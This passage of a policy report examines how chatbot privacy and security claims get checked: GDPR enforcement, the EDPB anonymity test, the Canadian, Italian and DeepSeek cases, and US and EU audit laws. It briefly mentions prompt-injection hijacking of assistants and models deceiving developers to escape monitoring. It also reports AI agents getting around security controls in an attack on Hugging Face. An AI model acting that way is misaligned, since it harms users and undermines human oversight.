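Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments into three kinds. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning. In "robustness" work, they choose their own methods, including attacks. In "supplementation", they lend the developer extra expertise or staff. The forum says these assessments can complement a company's internal work but can't replace it, and that developers should bring in outsiders "where appropriate".

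The first part is right, because a developer's engineers know where the chats are stored and no visiting auditor will test every build. But "where appropriate" lets the developer decide when an outside check happens and how thorough it is. In supplementation, outsiders do the company's work for it, so it isn't a check on the company. The forum's report is mainly about extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, and explicitly leaves out broader auditing, but its three categories suit a privacy audit quite well. Re-running a company's memorisation test would be confirmation, while planting new phrases and searching for them would be a robustness assessment.

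Another objection to outside evaluation, which would apply even if every evaluator were honest, is that it shifts the burden of proving safety from the company to the evaluators. A company that sells a risky product should arguably have to show that it is safe, as a drug maker must before selling a new medicine. Once outside evaluators are looking for faults, people may assume that the product is fine until somebody finds one. The evaluators, who often rely on the company for income, have a few weeks and whatever access it grants. If they find no serious problem, the company can announce that independent experts found none.

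One reply is that removing outside evaluators wouldn't return the burden of proof to the company. Where no law requires a developer to prove anything before release, the likely alternative to a weak outside check is relying on what the company says. Evaluators have also produced evidence that companies didn't volunteer, such as how easily adaptive attacks beat published defences. Evaluators do depend on the companies they assess, but paying them from a common fund and giving them a legal right of access would reduce that dependence. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of an employee's access, may see more but depend more on the company.

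I think the burden of proof depends on the rule attached to an audit. If a company may advertise thirty-day deletion unless an auditor finds a surviving chat, it gains from messy archives, because an auditor can't find chats in records that can't be searched. If the company may make the claim only after showing an auditor how each store deletes its records, the same mess counts against it. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the errors that reviewers should catch.

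A rule like this is harder to apply to prompt injection, since no developer can prove that every attack will fail. The rule could still require the company to show that a hijacked assistant cannot send mail to a new address without the user's approval. If the company couldn't show that, it couldn't give the assistant access to the inbox.

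## What have data protection authorities established about chatbots?

The GDPR already puts the burden of proof on companies, which must be able to show that they comply. Data protection authorities can demand the evidence. In their chatbot cases so far, the authorities have found out a good deal about what companies told people and whether the companies had a legal basis for using people's data, but much less about what the models memorised.

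### What the authorities can compel

Article 58 of the GDPR lists the powers of data protection authorities. An authority can demand information, inspect premises (subject to national rules on searches), access the personal data it needs, and carry out an audit. It can then order the company to answer a user's request, erase data, change a practice or stop using the data. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are half as high for other violations, including failure to report a data breach.

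Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cases that cross borders. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other authorities can object to its draft decisions, but can act alone only in limited circumstances. If a company has no base in the EU, any national authority can act, though it may have trouble collecting a fine.

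The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general privacy law to enforce and mostly relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The questions were mainly about children, but the FTC also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The answers are the companies' own descriptions of what they do, so someone still has to check them.

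FTC settlements often last 20 years and require the company to hire an independent assessor, who reviews its privacy or security programme every two years. Facebook accepted such terms in 2012. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on huge numbers of its users. In a second settlement, in 2019, Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty, and the FTC barred assessors from relying mainly on what management told them.

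An advantage of the American arrangement is that an assessor returns every two years and can notice that a control has lapsed. A European authority has more direct access but may examine a company only once.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. If it doesn't, the GDPR doesn't cover the model itself. The woman whose address was on the forum couldn't then use the GDPR to demand that the address be removed from the weights, although the law would still cover the developer's stored chats and training files.

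The answer came that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Authorities have to decide case by case, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Did the developer design the model to provide information about people in its training data? A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice is an example. If so, it isn't anonymous.
2. If not, how likely is it that someone could extract those people's data directly from the model, with little or no use of the chat window?
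3. How likely is it that someone could get such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident?
4. In judging both likelihoods, which means are the developer or other people reasonably likely to use? The authority considers cost, time, available technology and any other information that would help. It also considers people who were never supposed to have the model.
5. Are both likelihoods insignificant for every person whose data went into training? Only then is the model anonymous.

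A filter on the chatbot's replies isn't enough to satisfy this test. The EDPB notes that such measures may make it harder to get data through queries without changing the risk of direct extraction. Anyone can attempt direct extraction from an open-weight model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use.

The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for any person, so a low average leak rate isn't enough. A chatbot that reveals almost nobody's address could still fail because it reliably reveals one woman's. A developer of a large chatbot trained on the open web would probably struggle to prove that this never happens.

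The Board lists evidence that a developer could offer. The last column of this table applies what is known about each method.

| Evidence | What an authority would look for | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and cleaning of training data | Sources the developer left out; filters for personal details; reasons for keeping the rest | How much the filters missed |
| Training method | Steps against overfitting; differential privacy | Whether the guarantee is strong enough, and whether it protects a person or only a passage |
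| Code reviews and audits | Proof that engineers built the planned safeguards | How the finished model behaves |
| Attacks on the model | Who ran them, when, how and with what results | Whether another attack would work |
| Risk assessments and other records | Which attackers the developer considered, and what it did about them | Whether staff followed the documents |

None of these is conclusive. The EDPB warns that tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The attacks it names include membership inference and attempts to make a model repeat its training data.

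An authority could go through this whole list by reading the developer's own test results. But if it can't confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, the Board says it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Developers have another reason to claim that a model is anonymous. If a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the Board thinks the unlawful training shouldn't affect the model's later use. If personal data remains in the model, a hospital that rents it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

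### What has changed since the opinion

The opinion relied on 2014 criteria for anonymous data, which the EDPB is now replacing. In July, it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, which follows a ruling by the EU's highest court, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For example, a hospital might send an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. The hospital can still tell whose records they are, but the institute may be unable to, in which case the data could be anonymous for the institute.

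Under the draft, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis. The Board had already observed in 2024 that models don't usually contain records that someone could isolate or link, so the inference criterion will probably matter most for chatbots.

The EDPB cautions developers against relying on the argument that nobody has a reason to look for personal data in their models, and suggests that hackers and dishonest employees may be relevant in some cases. It also doesn't treat a contract that forbids customers from identifying people as equivalent to a legal ban.

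A companion draft covers web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers are more likely to be able to justify training on scraped data if they filter it, offer an opt-out and take measures against memorisation.

Lawmakers may change the GDPR itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train and run AI. This legal basis doesn't require consent, but at present a company using it must show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights don't outweigh it.

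The member states' governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the existing definition of personal data but add provisions for AI training. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could train on personal data under legitimate interest, and people would keep a right to object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, and his group argues that the safeguards in the text merely repeat duties that companies already have.

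None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the governments. If the governments' version becomes law, an authority will find it harder to object that a developer had no legal basis for training. It would have to argue more about whether the developer's safeguards work, which would require better technical evidence.

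### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's authority, the Garante, opened its case in March 2023, days after the bug that exposed the titles of other users' conversations. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy, continued to investigate, and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the Garante's allegations against OpenAI. The company had allegedly failed to report the March breach to the Garante, trained its models without a legal basis, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign across television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

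The Garante could have established all of this from OpenAI's documents and answers and from the sign-up process. None of the allegations required it to test what the model had memorised, so the case is weak evidence about whether it could have run such a test.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only the first. Gupta explains in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* that Ireland's authority had become the lead authority for OpenAI by the time the Garante decided. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court ruled only that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that OpenAI was innocent.

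OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time of the breach. If a company can move a case to another authority by opening an office during the investigation, the first authority may lose years of work. The one-stop shop keeps a company from facing a different decision in every country, but a rule that let the first authority finish the case would avoid wasting that work.

The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission also covers an inquiry into X over the use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI.

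### Canada's investigation of ChatGPT

The fullest public record of a data protection authority's methods comes from Canada. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and published their findings on May 6, 2026.

The full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), describes the evidence. OpenAI's lawyers supplied long written answers, which included the results of the company's own evaluations. Investigators interviewed several employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They also tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal commissioner's technical laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024.

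The investigators tested ChatGPT "from the perspective of a user". They created accounts, tried the data export tool, noted how often ChatGPT displayed a warning that it could be wrong, and explored whom it treated as a public figure. These black-box tests supported some of the findings. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the warnings weren't prominent enough, GPT-3.5 gave no sources, and GPT-4 gave them inconsistently. The exported data was hard to understand and sometimes incomplete.

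Most of the other findings rested on OpenAI's statements or records. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. The authorities concluded that the company had collected too much personal information, including sensitive details and information about children. Three of them also found that it lacked valid consent, while Quebec's authority found that it hadn't documented how it met its duties to inform people and, where necessary, obtain consent. OpenAI had released the models before finishing a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information.

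OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't make a trained model forget a particular person. Instead, it put the person's verified details on a blocklist, so that ChatGPT wouldn't show them, and filtered them out of future training. It also said that its models don't store copies of their training data. The authorities could have checked that claim with an extraction test, but they don't describe running one. Researchers have since extracted long passages of books from a later OpenAI model, so the claim is at least misleading if it implies that a model can't reproduce its training data.

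The outcome depended on where a person lived:

- The federal commissioner considered the complaint well founded and "conditionally resolved". That office can only make recommendations, unlike the provincial ones, which can issue orders.
- British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved, because training on scraped data broke the consent rules in their own laws.
- Quebec left the question of consent unresolved and conditionally resolved several others.

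By then OpenAI had retired both models. The federal commissioner's conclusion relied on changes to newer ones, especially a filter that masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. The authorities considered whether such measures were adequate, but they hadn't tested GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. An independent tester could have compared a sample of the training data before and after filtering and counted the phone numbers the filter missed.

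The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* also lists commitments OpenAI made, with deadlines. By August 2026 it had to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it might train on their chats. By November it had to make data exports easier to understand and test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. OpenAI must report every quarter until it has met all its commitments. The reports give the authorities a way to follow up, though they come from the company itself.

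### DeepSeek

The authorities moved much faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. According to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Italy banned it within 72 hours, and authorities in 13 European jurisdictions then opened investigations. The main concern was that the app sent users' data to China.

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The European Commission hasn't recognised China as having it, and DeepSeek hadn't shown that it had other safeguards in place. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *Google and Apple informed that the smart application DeepSeek does not meet* explains that this made DeepSeek's transfers of personal data to China illegal. A German authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

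Greece's data protection authority closed its investigation into DeepSeek in May 2025, a day after the company told it that it had appointed a representative in the EU, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*. The appointment gave the authority a contact but didn't change where users' data went.

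DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and agreed to cooperate. Asia Business Outlook's *South Korea accuses DeepSeek of transferring user data to China, US* reports that in April the country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to several firms in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the commission's recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), acceptance would have the force of a correction order and require a progress report within 60 days. By November 2025, the commission was saying that DeepSeek had made corrections.

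An investigator can establish transfers like these by recording the app's traffic, reading contracts and questioning the company. Tests of the model itself, such as CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek, wouldn't reveal them. A buyer who wanted to know about both data transfers and hijacking would have had to combine the findings of a data protection authority with those of an agency that tests models.

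Blocking the app also has limited effect because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so people can still run them on their own computers. Running a copy locally avoids the transfers to China, but the copy still contains whatever the model memorised in training.

### What the record shows about technical capacity

Of these cases, Canada's has the clearest evidence that an authority tested a chatbot, and its investigators had no more access to the models during those tests than a customer would. The Italian allegations and the transfer findings against DeepSeek didn't depend on testing a model, partly because of the questions the authorities asked. Showing that a company never obtained consent, for example, doesn't require knowing how to extract a phone number from a model's weights.

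The record shows that the authorities can examine policies, question engineers, follow data across borders and try a product as its users would. They may also be capable of deeper tests, but the record doesn't yet show that they can measure memorisation, check whether deleted chats survive in a backup, or attack an assistant with planted instructions as a skilled criminal would.

The four Canadian authorities say they worked together to share expertise and resources and to avoid duplicating work. Even with a laboratory, they took three years, and by then the models they had tested were out of use. The EDPB expects authorities to judge the "scope, frequency, quantity and quality" of a developer's tests, which requires staff who can recognise a weak attack.

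## Which laws require outside audits, and what have such laws achieved?

When a regulator lacks the staff to test a chatbot, lawmakers can require the developer to hire an outside auditor. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. But its law, like most recent ones, covers catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons, and an auditor could comply fully with it without checking whether deleted chats are gone. Earlier audit laws for hiring software and online platforms also suggest that requiring audits doesn't ensure they are useful.

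### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A chatbot trained with slightly less computing power falls outside the law, even if many people share private financial information with it.

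The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the main duties start on January 1, 2028. From then, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

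From the same date, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required topics, whether the developer follows it, and whether the developer published risk summaries for its new models. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the Act, so the audit covers incident reporting only to the extent that the framework does.

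Because the company writes the framework, it largely sets the standard it is audited against. If the framework says that the company tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place. But if it doesn't say how hard the testers should try, even a weak test would comply. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's law, compares this kind of audit to a detective who checks only that the suspect's alibi is consistent. The essay recommends that outsiders repeat the developer's tests and also attack its safeguards. An Illinois auditor might do some of this, but the statute doesn't require it.

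The Act gives the auditor fairly strong rights of access. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The statute doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, its weights or the company's logs, so a company that wanted to limit the audit could argue that each is excluded. The company may also make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Those restrictions are reasonable for a description of how the weights are guarded, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare a document read in March with an engineer's account in May, or to defend a finding the company disputes.

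Auditors must have demonstrated competence and have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still unsettled for AI. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

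Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. The state's attorney general and the emergency management agency that administers the Act also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the company to make the same redactions in what it shows them, so they might have only the company's explanation of why a passage is missing.

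The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Companies can incur these penalties for failing to get an audit or to follow their own frameworks. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A bad report could cost a company more in lost business, if the redactions leave enough for customers to understand it.

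### Which privacy and security claims the Illinois audit reaches

The Illinois audit would deal with the eight claims contained in "this chatbot is private and secure" roughly as follows.

| Claim | Would the audit reach it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't give away personal data from its training text | No |
| The developer doesn't train on opted-out users' chats | No |
| Deleted chats are gone by the promised date | No |
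| Only authorised staff can read chats | No |
| One user can't see another's chats | No |
| Planted text can't make the chatbot send out a user's data | Only if the framework treats planted instructions as a route to catastrophe |
| Outsiders can't steal the weights | Yes, for weights the company hasn't released |
| The audited system is the one people use | Partly, because a substantially modified model needs a new published report |

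The framework has to describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff. This seems to include the weights behind a closed chatbot, since the company has released the product but not the weights. An auditor could therefore compare the promised safeguards with the actual access lists and the results of mock thefts. But the Act doesn't set a required level of security, so a company could pass the audit by promising and maintaining defences that would stop only an opportunistic criminal.

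The Act also counts unauthorised copying of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal gang stole a complete copy of a model without causing such harm, the Act would not require the company to report the theft unless another ground applied.

The Act covers almost no ordinary privacy failures. If a contractor lost a laptop containing a million users' conversations, many of those users would suffer, but the loss wouldn't involve a weapon, a rogue model or fifty injuries. The Act bans false statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, so a false promise about deleting data wouldn't breach it. Its whistleblower rules protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, so an engineer who revealed that deleted chats were still in the archive would have to rely on other laws for protection.

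The June 2026 break-in at the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical safety incident either, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

A company could put privacy promises in its framework, which would give the auditor a reason to check them, but the company could then be penalized for breaking any of them.

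### California, New York and the bills that are not yet law

Several other American measures appear in news reports as audit laws, and most of them don't require an audit.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| California, SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | No, it sets up a voluntary scheme |
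| California, AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by January 2029 | No, it regulates people who do audits |
| California, SB 1119 | Enacted | Yes, on child safety |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; in force from January 2027 | No |
| California, ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Bill, introduced December 7, 2026 | It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies |
| Federal, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | It would |

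**SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the model for much of the Illinois law. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach as a way to avoid both regulating too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may let people get hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

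Carnegie's team accepts that verification needs work. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including how detailed a framework has to be, which affects how much an auditor could check.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a harder line in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites an expert report that California commissioned, which used the tobacco industry to show why disclosure isn't enough. Cigarette companies distorted public understanding even though good evidence existed. This seems the better argument where privacy is concerned, because outsiders can sometimes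 catch a chatbot behaving dangerously but have almost no way of noticing that a published account of a company's databases is wrong.

**SB 813**, which was meant to help with verification, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or drop them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in their own cybersecurity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

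An earlier version would have rewarded developers for taking part by making them immune from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping immunity was probably right. Immunity would have attracted many developers, but it would also have given each of them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed by their models would have borne the losses. The remaining incentive is modest, and the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well.

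**AB 1405** will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register first, starting in January 2029, and will let the public report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, and doesn't mention catastrophes. If the registry uses the same definition, it would cover audits of opt-out settings under California's privacy law, making AB 1405 one of the few new laws that could directly improve privacy audits.

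The rules on auditor independence became weaker before the bill was enacted. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) preserves the earlier drafts, in which an auditor couldn't take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The enacted version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must also turn down work where a financial or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An auditor could apparently still join a company immediately after completing its audit, unless a regulator decided that this general rule forbade it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements, under certain conditions, because their own board already supervises them.

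**SB 1119**, known as Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation, to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits of their compliance. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law with either requirement. It also requires operators to verify ages, which may mean collecting more personal data about everyone. According to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports stay confidential, and the attorney general publishes an annual report on them from 2028. Parents will therefore learn how the industry as a whole is doing, but perhaps not whether the chatbot their child uses passed its audit.

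Business groups objected to the cost. The California Assembly's *SB 1119*, an analysis for legislators, records that a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the duties overly prescriptive, and that the American Innovators Network expected them to burden start-ups most. The second complaint has some merit, since an audit costs a small firm a larger share of its income. The Illinois law avoids this problem by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, but their chatbots aren't any safer for children.

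New York's RAISE Act does not require outside audits. Under both the RAISE Act and SB 53, developers assess and disclose their own practices, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Another California rule comes closer to a privacy and security audit than any of these, although it wasn't written for AI. Regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses that handle large amounts of Californians' personal information to complete a yearly cybersecurity audit. Those with revenue above $100 million have until April 1, 2028, to complete the first one. The audit covers access controls, encryption, and how the business stores and disposes of data, so it bears on who can read a chat and whether deletion works. But the auditor may be an employee who is independent of the security team, and the business sends the regulator a certification, not the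 report. Like a SOC 2 report, the audit would also miss a model reproducing a person's address from its weights.

The **ASSURE Act** would go much further if it passed. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 generally allows, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

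Bauer-Kahan's main evidence is an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and got around security controls. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report, so the public has had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. If an attack on that scale may fall below the threshold, a leak of stored conversations is unlikely to meet it.

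The California bill still focuses on catastrophic risk, and its evaluators might never examine data deletion records. In a new approach, the state would choose the evaluators instead of the developer. The bill is one of several for the session that starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). Another would limit the computing resources that companies can use for some AI development.

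### What the EU can examine

The European Union's AI Act gives a public body the power to examine general-purpose models, but it doesn't require their developers to hire an auditor.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, so the EU rules cover more models.

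These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal would not change the dates for general-purpose models.

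The AI Office normally begins by asking for documents. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. This avoids two weaknesses of the Illinois scheme, because the developer can't choose the examiner or hide the findings from regulators. However, the Illinois audit is mandatory, while the Office doesn't have to examine any model in a given year.

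A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic, but it weakens the incentive to train more evaluators, since a company can benefit from a shortage.

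Signatories must state which attackers their cybersecurity defences should stop, including at least non-state outsiders and dishonest insiders. That is close to SL3 on the RAND scale, so it is more demanding than Illinois's open-ended requirement to describe some practices. As in Illinois, the requirement mainly protects the model. The four risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Privacy can be covered as a risk to fundamental rights if the effects are large enough to be systemic.

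Europe has therefore split the job between two kinds of authority. The AI Office can look inside a model but mainly looks for large-scale dangers. A data protection authority can demand a company's deletion logs, though it has little record of testing models. The woman whose address was on the forum would need a regulator that has the AI Office's power to inspect models and is responsible for protecting personal data.

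### New York City's audits of hiring tools

No Illinois audit has taken place yet, so the best evidence on how such laws work comes from older laws. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or filters job candidates. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

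The audit centres on one number for each race and sex:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated anything under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city didn't adopt that or any other limit, so this law doesn't stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

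For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers. The students found only 18 audits, or just under 5%, and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor in a decision or can overrule a human's conclusion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

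Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. People in the business disagreed about what an auditor was, and the interviews revealed four different roles under that name. The law also rested on the mistaken assumption that publishing a number would be enough to stop employers from using biased tools.

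Even a published audit can be hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) examines the reports published under the law. One difficulty is that the city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female candidates. At one, the tool passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and at the other it passes 30% of the men and 50% of the women. At each employer, the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher one is 0.6. In the combined data, the tool passes 40% of each sex, so the ratio is 1. Averaging a chatbot's leak rate over all its business customers could likewise hide a high rate for one of them.

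Enforcement was also weak. The city relied mostly on complaints, and candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know employers are using. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

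### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more audits, because the companies it covers can't easily decide that they are exempt. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for a yearly independent audit of how it handles issues such as illegal content, advertising and risks to fundamental rights. The law can also apply to chatbots, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025.

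The EU's Digital Services Act is the strictest of these laws on several points. The platform must give auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions. An audit firm can't sell the platform certain other services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor finds a failing, the platform has a month to say what it will do about it or explain why it won't follow the recommendation. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying rules.

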